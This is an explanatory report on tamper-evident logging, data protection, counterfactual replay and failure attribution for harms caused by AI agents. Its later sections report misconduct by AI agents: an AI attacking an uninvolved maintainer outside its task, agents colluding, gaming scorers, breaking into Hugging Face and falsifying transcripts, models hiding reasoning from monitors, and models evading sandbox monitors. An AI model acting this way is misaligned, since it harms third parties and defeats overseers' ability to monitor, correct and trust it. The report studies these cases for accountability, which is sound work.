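The recording software can sign each root, which shows whose key was used. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs highest on a four-level scale of integrity, above hash-chained logs, append-only logs and logs with no protection. A signature protects the log against people who don't hold the signing key, but an owner who holds it can rewrite the log and sign it again.

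An outside timestamp mostly prevents the owner from passing off an edited log as the original. The owner's software sends the log's root hash to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement of when it received the hash. The service never receives the log. If the software did this at 14:05 on the day of the signing and the owner edited the log later, the edited log would have a different root hash, and the owner could not get a 14:05 timestamp for it.

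A timestamped hash can reveal that a record was changed, but restoring the original requires a full copy held by somebody else, such as the shop's accountant or insurer. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that if the only copy of the contents disappears, the published hash proves only that a log existed.

A dishonest owner could also keep two logs from the start, one with the words about contracts and one without, and later produce whichever was more useful. A timestamping service would stamp both. To prevent this, the owner has to publish one numbered series of roots where everyone can see it, so that anyone can spot a second root with the same number. Bindschaedler and colleagues caught all ten split histories in their test by comparing them with published roots, but caught none by checking one log at a time.

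They publish their roots on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single company can rewrite it. They argue that companies in a dispute may never have agreed on whom to trust, but accept that a timestamping service or shared public log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have an agreed auditor. A small shop probably doesn't need a blockchain, because a court may accept a timestamp from a reputable service even if the parties never agreed on one, and EU law presumes that timestamps from officially approved providers are accurate.

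### Integrity, completeness and truth

These methods all protect the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed what the recorder wrote. A log must also be complete, with nothing relevant missing, and accurate, with each entry correct when the software wrote it. Cryptography does little to ensure that a log is complete and nothing to ensure that its entries were correct when written.

An intruder who takes over the recorder can rewrite, without detection, any entries added since it last published a root hash. If the agent produces one entry a second and the recorder publishes a root hash every 100 entries, the intruder can alter up to 100 seconds of history. Publishing every 1,000 entries instead raises that limit to about 17 minutes.

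Hashes can show that an entry was removed after the recorder committed to it, but they can't reveal an act that never reached the recorder. If the agent signed the contract through a browser window that the recorder didn't cover, the chain would be intact but wouldn't include the signing. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) measured this problem in an experimental recorder. The recorder captured every expected model call and every expected call to tools connected through MCP, a common standard, but across ten test scenarios it captured on average about 65% of the kinds of evidence that each scenario should have produced.

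Other people's records are an easy way to check whether an agent's log is complete. If the bank statement shows a payment that the log lacks, the log is missing an entry.

No comparable method shows whether an entry was true when it was made. If the software mislabels the organiser's email as a message from the owner, the hash chain preserves the mistake. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it. Prompt timestamps give some protection, because the owner would have to falsify the entry before knowing which falsehood would be useful, as would a broker who left the discretion mark off an order ticket.

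### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

The agent must not be able to edit the record, delete it or stop the recording. An agent that can run commands on a computer can often change the files there, including its own log. Even without a motive to hide anything, an agent told to free up disk space might delete old logs. The Hugging Face incident, which involved falsified records, suggests that the danger is real.

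A safer arrangement puts a separate program between the agent and its tools, under a different user account and preferably on a different machine. To sign a contract, for example, the agent sends a request to this program, which records the request, carries it out and records the result. Only this program has the passwords for the tools, so the agent can't bypass it, and only it has the key that signs the log. It records the request before acting because a crash between signing the contract and recording the result would otherwise leave no entry in the log.

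This arrangement protects the record from the agent but not from the deployer, who runs the separate program and may be a defendant. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running that program inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the deployer hadn't replaced the program with a version that records less. They have not built this yet, and it wouldn't capture acts that don't pass through the program.

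### What tamper-evident records cost

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small open-source library that records technical events and human decisions in the same hash chain. Its example is a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators could look up which version of the model was running, which prompt template it used, and who approved its release and on what conditions. Such evidence could show whether design caused a harm. The paper calls the overhead modest but gives no timings or storage figures.

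Other researchers have measured how much time and storage a protected record takes. Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per entry, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes per entry instead of 272. A task with 1,000 steps would therefore need about a twentieth of a second and half a megabyte. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports 22.42 microseconds per entry for a different system. That is 93 times as long as adding the entry to an unprotected list, but one processor core could still record about 44,600 entries a second. A model usually takes seconds to respond, so nobody would notice delays this short.

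Publishing the roots is cheap too, on the right network. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one root per 100 entries costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures are rough because fees fluctuate and most of the test data was artificial.

Bottlenecks are more likely where many agents report to one server. When Seyedkazemi Ardebili had 314 machines in ten regions send records to NovaFabric, it lost no records but accepted only about 62 a second, and the slowest 1% of requests took almost 27 seconds or longer. The cause was how the server queued its work, which engineers can presumably fix.

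But half a kilobyte cannot hold a long email or a web page. Storing the full text of everything an agent reads takes much more space, and most of the objections to keeping records at all are about this text.

### Data protection and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain retains in a similar form, allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. People can ask an organisation to erase their data, but it may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. The shop owner could therefore keep the organiser's email during the dispute, but would find it much harder to justify keeping every email the agent has ever read in case one matters someday.

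Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on AI agents on 8 January 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *ICO tech futures report*, 2026). The report sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance (Inside Privacy, *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*). The ICO warns that organisations may define an agent's purpose too broadly, and that agents may process more personal information than a task requires. It also criticises systems that have no way to monitor or stop what an agent does. A deployer therefore has to limit the personal information its agents process while also monitoring them, which produces records.

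The ICO's emphasis on design partly solves this problem. An agent without access to the customer database can't copy customers' details into its log, so restricting what the agent can read also shrinks the record without weakening the evidence.

For the data that remains, Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the main log and keeping the full text in a separate store with stricter access. If somebody asks for erasure, the deployer can delete the full text without breaking the chain, and the remaining hash can still be used to check a copy that someone else kept. In the trade-fair example, the organiser could produce the sent email, and anyone could check whether it matched what the agent read. But an organiser who had planted an instruction in the email would have little reason to produce it.

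A bare hash also does little to hide a short text. Someone can find out whether an entry is "approved" or "refused" by hashing both words and comparing the results with the stored hash. Adding a long random number to each text before hashing prevents this, provided the deployer deletes the number along with the text. Even then, the hash may count as personal data while anyone can still link it to a person.

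Deleting a text from every backup is tedious, so some designs encrypt the text and destroy the key instead. In Agent Flight Recorder, each batch of entries has a key derived from a master secret, and each entry has a key derived from the batch key. Destroying an entry's key doesn't make its text permanently unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. Destroying the batch key as well doesn't help if someone still has the master secret, which can be used to regenerate both. Independent random keys would be easier to destroy, but the deployer would have to manage many more of them. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR.

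Passwords and access tokens are a simpler case because an investigator rarely needs their exact characters. NovaFabric removes them and adds a signed statement that it has done so. In a test after repairs to its rules, it removed all 14 types of planted credentials and none of the nine harmless lookalikes. It could still miss a credential in an unfamiliar format.

### Legal advice, trade secrets and staff

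If a shop owner asks an agent to draft a letter to a lawyer about the sponsorship, a copy of the letter stays in the log. Legal privilege generally protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers from disclosure, and few companies will keep a full log if the other side can read their legal advice in it. The recorder can encrypt such entries separately and leave their times and hashes visible. A judge or a neutral lawyer could then open a disputed entry and decide whether it is privileged. Without this check, a manager could hide any instruction by copying in the company's lawyer.

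Trade secrets are a problem mainly between companies. A developer may refuse to show its system prompt to a deployer, let alone to the deployer's opponent in court. Ojewale and colleagues propose that the developer publish a signed reference to the prompt, with its hash and a few harmless details such as the version number. If a court later orders disclosure, everyone can use the hash to confirm that the developer has produced the right text. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the prompt includes an instruction to favour expensive purchases.

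Some designers also record less because of secrecy. Agent Flight Recorder leaves out reasoning traces, partly because model companies may prohibit customers from logging them. This helps the companies avoid some embarrassment, but investigators lose material that might explain why an agent misread an instruction.

Employees worry about their privacy because a log of everything they ask an agent shows how fast they work, what they don't understand and perhaps that they asked about a medical appointment. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not become an excuse for surveillance of workers or users, and want access to the logs to be limited and recorded. These limits protect employees only if the managers who control access follow them.

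Splitting the key makes the rule harder to break. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The company receives the point (1, 10), a staff representative (2, 13) and an outside lawyer (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a different arithmetic, but the idea is the same.)

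Two keyholders can still collude, and if two lose their shares, everyone is permanently locked out. A split key also doesn't protect against a court order addressed to all three keyholders. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a similar limit in their scheme. An auditor who needs three entries can be given only the keys to those entries, but one who obtains the batch key by subpoena can read the whole batch.

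### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court can order a company to keep records it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 over the use of its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

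In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, Willison noted with alarm that the order applied even to supposedly temporary chats. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The order covered ordinary consumer accounts and most business customers who used OpenAI's models through their own software. It did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise and education versions, or customers with zero-retention agreements, whose data OpenAI had never stored.

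OpenAI objected that the demand to preserve data was overbroad and broke its privacy commitments. The two sides eventually agreed to the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to continue preserving the outputs of accounts linked to a list of websites.

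The news organisations then obtained an order for 20 million chats. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards: a sample of 20 million from tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting how the parties could use the chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied, though OpenAI still calls the demand an invasion of privacy.

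The dispute over deletion continued in July 2026, when the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for what a lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the evidence allegedly destroyed includes ChatGPT conversation logs. No ruling on these allegations had been reported by early December 2026.

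The court's safeguards would work badly in a dispute about an AI agent. A sample without names can show how often ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles, but in the trade-fair example the court needs one particular conversation and has to know who wrote each line, which it couldn't tell if the names were removed. The shop owner also can't count on the model company for a copy, since the company may have deleted the conversation after 30 days or never stored it.

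### Tiered retention and sealed access

A deployer can keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. For the purchasing agent, with invented periods that any statutory minimum would override, the scheme might look like this:

| Part of the record | How long | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of prompts, emails, web pages and tool results | 90 days | Any two of three keyholders |
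| Contracts, payments and approvals, with the instructions in force at the time | Six years | The owner and the shop's accountant |
| Step numbers, times, hashes and signatures | Six years | Anyone checking the log |

When someone reports a harm, the recorder stops deleting any records connected with that task. This works well if the owner discovers the sponsorship the next morning. If the organiser waits four months before sending a bill, the recorder will still have the contract and the cap, but it will already have deleted the price list that the agent read at step 9, which was the best evidence that a cheaper stand was available.

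The deployer should keep the source of each note in the agent's saved memory for as long as the note is in use, or delete both. Otherwise, if the agent saves a note that the shop takes sponsorships and the email it came from is deleted after 90 days, the note can keep influencing the agent with no record of where it came from.

Investigators don't need access to the whole log either. Suppose a court appoints an examiner for the trade-fair dispute. The keyholders release the keys for steps 1 to 18, the examiner checks the texts against the timestamped root, and the recorder logs each entry the examiner opens. If the owner offers only steps 1, 2 and 18, the examiner can tell from the numbering that 15 are missing and ask for them. Times and tool names usually stay readable, so even a sealed log can reveal that an employee was using the agent at three in the morning.

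## Working out the cause of a harm from the record

An unaltered log shows what an agent read and did, and in what order. To find the cause of a harm, a court also needs to know what the agent would have done if one of the texts it read had been missing or one setting had been different. The usual legal test is but-for causation, under which something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

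When people cause harm, courts mostly apply this test by making an educated guess, because nobody can rerun a car crash with a sober driver. With software, investigators can sometimes do better by using counterfactual replay, in which they run the agent again from the recorded conditions with one element changed and see whether the harm still occurs.

### Replaying the sponsorship

In the trade-fair example, a replay would go like this:

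1. The investigators load the same model, agent software and settings, and give the agent the owner's cap and request as recorded.
2. They replace the real tools with stand-ins that return the recorded emails and price lists, so that no replay can sign a real contract.
3. They run the agent 100 times without changing anything, and count how often it buys the sponsorship.
4. They change one element, run the agent another 100 times and compare the counts.

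One run of each version would prove little, because a model chooses its words partly at random and may buy the sponsorship in one run and a plain stand in the next. Suppose the investigators get these invented results:

| Version | Sponsorships in 100 replays | Drop from the recorded version | Standard error of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 40 | – | – |
| Without "whatever it takes" | 10 | 30 points | 5.7 points |
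| Without the organiser's text | 36 | 4 points | 6.9 points |
| With the cap enforced by the software | 0 | 40 points | 4.9 points |

The standard error measures how much the drop would typically vary by luck if the investigators repeated the whole exercise. For two versions with sponsorship rates *p₁* and *p₂* and *n* replays each, it is

√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n*).

For the owner's phrase, this gives √(0.0024 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. The 30-point drop is more than five times as large, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The 4-point drop for the organiser's text is smaller than its own standard error, so the investigators can't tell from these replays whether the text made any difference. If its true effect were 4 points, they would need about 1,200 replays of each version for the drop to reach twice its standard error.

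The zero in the last row depends more on the software than on the model, because a contract tool that rejects everything above 5,000 euros will reject the sponsorship however often the agent tries.

### From 100 replays to one contract

The dispute is about a single contract, so a court will want to know how likely it is that the owner's phrase was necessary for this particular sponsorship. A first answer is the excess fraction, the share of sponsorships that disappear when the phrase does:

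(40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 75%.

At least 75% of the sponsorships in the runs with the phrase would not have happened without it. Imagine that each of the 100 runs with the phrase has a twin with the same random draws but without the phrase. Forty of the runs end in a sponsorship, but only ten of the twins do. If all ten of those twins belong to runs that ended in a sponsorship, the phrase was necessary for the other 30 of the 40 sponsorships, which is 75%. If some of the ten belong to runs that ended without a sponsorship, the phrase was necessary for more than 30.

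Jin Tian and Judea Pearl proved the general result in 2000. The excess fraction is a lower bound on the probability of necessity if the investigators decide which runs contain the phrase, keep everything else the same, and reproduce the chances the agent faced on the day. It equals that probability if, in addition, the phrase never stops the agent from buying a sponsorship it would otherwise have bought.

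In a civil case, the party making a claim usually has to show that it is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. The excess fraction of 75% meets that standard, but with 100 replays of each version, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 87%, so the true value could be only slightly above 50%. A few hundred more replays would narrow the range. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and 75% is far below that.

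Some American courts already use this arithmetic in cases about drugs and chemicals. The excess fraction exceeds 50% exactly when the exposure more than doubles the risk, so lawyers argue over whether a study found a doubling. Those studies are about other people, who may differ from the plaintiff in relevant ways. Replays fit the individual case better because they use the same agent and the same texts.

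The organiser's text may have been necessary for many more sponsorships than the lower bound suggests. That bound, the excess fraction, is (40 − 36) ÷ 40 = 10%. But a pushy email might persuade the agent in some runs and put it off in others by looking like a scam. Suppose it persuaded the agent in 20 runs and put it off in 16 different ones. The totals would still be 40 and 36, yet the text would have been necessary for half of the 40 sponsorships. To rule this out, the investigators would have to read the runs in which the agent declined and look for signs that the email had put it off.

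### When instruction and design are both causes

By the same arithmetic, the missing check on contracts has an excess fraction of 100%. Added to the 75% for the owner's phrase, that makes 175%. The total can exceed 100% because the fractions are not shares of the blame. Each compares the recorded version with a different alternative, and a sponsorship that needed both the phrase and the missing check counts towards both fractions.

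The instruction and the design can each pass the but-for test, so replays can't be used to choose between them. Many irrelevant facts would pass the test too, including the owner's decision to open a shop. Courts have to choose using other rules, such as whether the harm was a foreseeable result of what each party did and how much care each took.

A causal finding also doesn't settle what the owner authorised. "Whatever it takes" may have triggered the purchase because this model interprets the idiom far more literally than a sensible assistant would. Investigators could test that by giving the same texts to other models. If a comparable model bought the sponsorship in only 2 runs out of 100, the owner would have a good argument that the developer's design led the model to treat an ordinary phrase as permission for a 24,000 euro contract.

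The but-for test can also miss every cause of a harm. Suppose the owner's phrase and the organiser's text were each enough alone to produce 40 sponsorships in 100 replays. Removing either one would leave the count at 40, so neither would look like a cause. Courts have long had the same problem when two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed, and many courts treat both fires as causes. Investigators can spot such cases by also removing both texts at once.

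### What can spoil a replay

Nobody can rerun the original event exactly. The random draws behind it are usually lost, and even at the setting meant to remove randomness, tiny rounding differences between servers can change a word and then everything after it. Replays can therefore only estimate the probability of a harm under certain conditions.

Investigators also have to choose which step to rerun the agent from. If they delete "whatever it takes" from the owner's request and rerun from the beginning, they measure the phrase's full effect. If they start at step 17, just before the agent read the organiser's email, the agent still has its notes from the first 16 steps, which the phrase may have shaped. A late start would therefore understate the effect of the owner's request, but it suits questions about the email because it keeps more of what actually happened that day.

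A replay requires the original model, and companies regularly retire models. Replaying the instructions on a newer model gives only weak evidence of how the old one behaved. The shop owner can't keep a copy of a commercial model, so usually only the developer has this part of the evidence.

Websites that have since changed are easier to deal with, provided the record includes copies of the pages. But an agent rerun without the phrase may look for a page the original agent never opened, such as the price list of a different fair, and the record will have no copy of it. The investigators then have to make up a plausible page, often with the help of another model. If the page is unconvincing, the agent may treat the exercise as a test and behave differently.

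### A real replay by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate one of its own tests. In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person unconnected to the evaluation. The people it targeted appear in the model's reasoning as "personas", meaning simulated characters in the exercise.

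One explanation was therefore a mistake of fact, which better information from the testers might have prevented. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the episode from the summary of earlier work that the agent's software had produced just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a separate program without internet access simulated the replies from the model's tools.

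After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Leaving out the facts was probably not a but-for cause of the attacks, because supplying them changed nothing. The lack of an explicit prohibition matters more, since adding one prevented 22 of 25 attacks. That estimate is rough, because 25 attacks is a small sample and because a deployer would normally put a prohibition in the standing instructions, where it might work better or worse than in a summary.

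The researchers also compared models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, its GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The models all faced the same scenarios, so differences this large point to how their developers built them. But newer Anthropic models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may have been better at recognising the test rather than safer. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in its reasoning in 89% of these runs, and the researchers left it out of the replay analysis because it was too aware of the simulation.

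### Finding the decisive step automatically

An agent's log may run to hundreds of steps, and replaying the task with each one changed would take a lot of computing. Researchers have therefore tried having AI models read the log of a failed task and identify the step where it went wrong, which they call failure attribution.

In 2025 Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a test of working out the cause of a failure from the record. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, and human annotators marked the agent responsible and the decisive error in each. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. In its example, one agent fetches a table of film rankings at step 12. Another agent makes the decisive error at step 16, when it compares two rankings but overlooks *Demon Slayer*,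 which is in the table. So at step 19 the team answers that the rankings share five films instead of six.

The best method in the 2025 paper named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in only 14.2%. Deng and colleagues' method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces the failure back through that map. It names the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that accuracy is always easier to raise for agents than for steps, because one agent may act many times and a method can name the right agent while picking the wrong step.

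A stronger model is not necessarily better at finding the step that caused a failure. *CoLFA* (2026) presents a method that found the exact step in 46.2% of the Who&When runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and in 46.7% with a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Both models were given the correct answer to the failed task, which investigators of a real harm seldom have. On another set of runs, which averaged 156 steps and did not include the correct answers, the method's best result was 23.6%.

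Methods score much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer collection in which researchers inserted the errors deliberately. The method in *ReCast* (2026) finds 91.4% of those errors after training on similar examples, but only 45% and 33% of the errors in the two parts of the original Who&When. *RecordRoute* (2026) reports finding 88.5% of the inserted errors but 27% of those in a set of 218 natural failures. Its program still found about 87% of the inserted errors when its developers hid the task and the words that carried the content, so it may partly be recognising traces of the insertion. On logs from agent software it had not seen in training, the program did no better overall than always blaming the last step.

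These programs are more useful for drawing up a shortlist. On 126 natural failures in another test, *RecordRoute* ranked the decisive step first 37% of the time and in its top three 78% of the time. An investigator could replay those three steps when replaying every step would be impractical.

The labels are also less reliable than the percentages suggest, because annotators usually decide what would have made the task succeed just by reading the record. *CoLFA* acknowledges that its attributions still need to be checked by correcting the steps and rerunning the agents. Some newer methods include reruns, and Deng and colleagues list several that correct a step and continue from there. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin of a failure, which is the earliest departure from the right course that led to it. In the trade-fair example, the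 failure might originate at step 9, when the agent skips over a price list with cheap stands, while a confirmation at step 18 could still have prevented the contract.

In this research, too, the "responsible agent" is always a piece of software. A program may correctly trace the failure to the purchasing agent at step 18, but that does not show a court whether the owner, the developer or the organiser should pay.

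### Whether reasoning traces show what drove an action

Reading the agent's reasoning trace, the text it wrote while working out what to do, would be much quicker than either method if the trace reliably gave the real reason. Still, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the trace can reveal far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and final outputs alone.

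But a trace can leave out something that affected the decision. In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and picked out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. An honest account would have mentioned the hint in those cases, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the trade-fair example, the organiser's email could likewise have changed the decision without appearing in the agent's reasoning.

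A trace can also contain a reason that made no difference to what the agent did. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by saying that the maintainer was simulated, yet it attacked just as often when the summary made clear that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". The model's justifications were frequently invalid, and all the invalid ones they found favoured carrying on. In one, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers could discover that the simulation claim made no difference only because they changed whether the maintainer appeared to be real and compared how often the model attacked. The same test would work on any reason an agent gives. They still consider the traces crucial to understanding the incident.

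Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), warned that the ability to monitor a model's behaviour through its reasoning might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Early in 2026 OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to interpret, but cautioned that this might not last. By September it was describing a decline. According to The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI reported in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning contains less "incriminating information" about its own misbehaviour. The reasoning traces were often shorter, and left out or weakened the evidence that a monitor would need.

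AISI's report of 2 December 2026 found the same trend across several models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A separate estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider range of tasks and arrived at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, with considerable uncertainty.

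A person takes a few minutes to decide whether to accept a sponsorship. If the mathematics results also hold for decisions like this, which nobody has shown, a current model could make the whole decision without writing down any of its reasoning. In that case, an empty trace would be very weak evidence that the agent did not consider the owner's cap or the organiser's pressure.

AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. As 凤凰网科技 notes, this was a test with explicit instructions, and the report has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

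A record should keep both an agent's reasoning traces and its actions, because checking actions alone can miss harmful behaviour. In another of AISI's tests, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Investigators should still treat the trace as evidence that may be slanted in the agent's favour.

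### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what investigators can and can't learn from a very large record. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program and bring back a piece of data as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that the agent should use only one specified weakness and would fail if it used another approach.

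The instructions therefore excluded the steps the agents took, and many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's actions and raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it.

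For the first two visits, the investigators worked from only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The larger set substantially changed the investigators' understanding. They learned, for example, that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for the name of a project phase, was the name of an agent. A court could misread the record in the same way if it lets one side choose the relevant transcripts.

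METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had discovered a way to leave one another messages. Many had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited through the specified weakness. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked. Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

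The investigators checked how complete the transcripts were by taking 100 messages at random from the message board and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and tested their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

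Most transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full, many running to millions of tokens. The investigators gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One did not state clearly that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR can't rule out that it misled the investigators, although they noticed no case of it.

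The agreed scope left out several things a court would want to know. It covered 26 June to 13 July, so it excluded the message boards that agents used during training in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and how well the company investigated itself.

OpenAI gives some of the missing details in its technical report, which METR did not check. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the message board when the company repaired the affected system on 5 and 6 July.

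The but-for test works poorly on any single agent here. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack quickly joined in, so removing one of them would almost certainly have changed nothing. The test works better on the conditions the agents shared. Without the impossible tasks, fewer agents would have looked for ways to cheat, and without the board they could hardly have cooperated. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full abilities, and METR thinks those safeguards would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

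Instructions also played a part, but they came from other agents rather than from people. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work traceable to it. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents accepted the work.

Replays could have measured how much each of these explanations contributed, for example by giving the same agents only solvable tasks. But about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR could not query it, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers couldn't either. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but replays with it would reveal little about how the research model would have behaved.

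## Legal duties to keep records, and what happens when they are missing

The shop owner in the trade-fair example probably had to keep the signed contract for tax purposes, but no general law in the EU, the US or Singapore required a log of the purchasing agent's instructions. Banks and brokers have their own record-keeping duties. For most other businesses, the law deals with missing records mainly after a dispute has begun.

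### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to a general logging law, but it requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, such as AI used as a safety component of a medical device. An agent that buys things for a shop is in neither group. If the shop owner used the same agent to shortlist job applicants, it would normally count as high-risk.

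Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires developers ("providers" in the Act) to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after sale, and letting the deployer monitor it in use.

The developer (under Article 19) and the deployer (under Article 26) must each keep these logs, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. Neither article requires the developer and the deployer to combine their logs. The definition of a deployer quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's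 *Article 12* excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a private person with a shopping agent would have no duty to keep anything.

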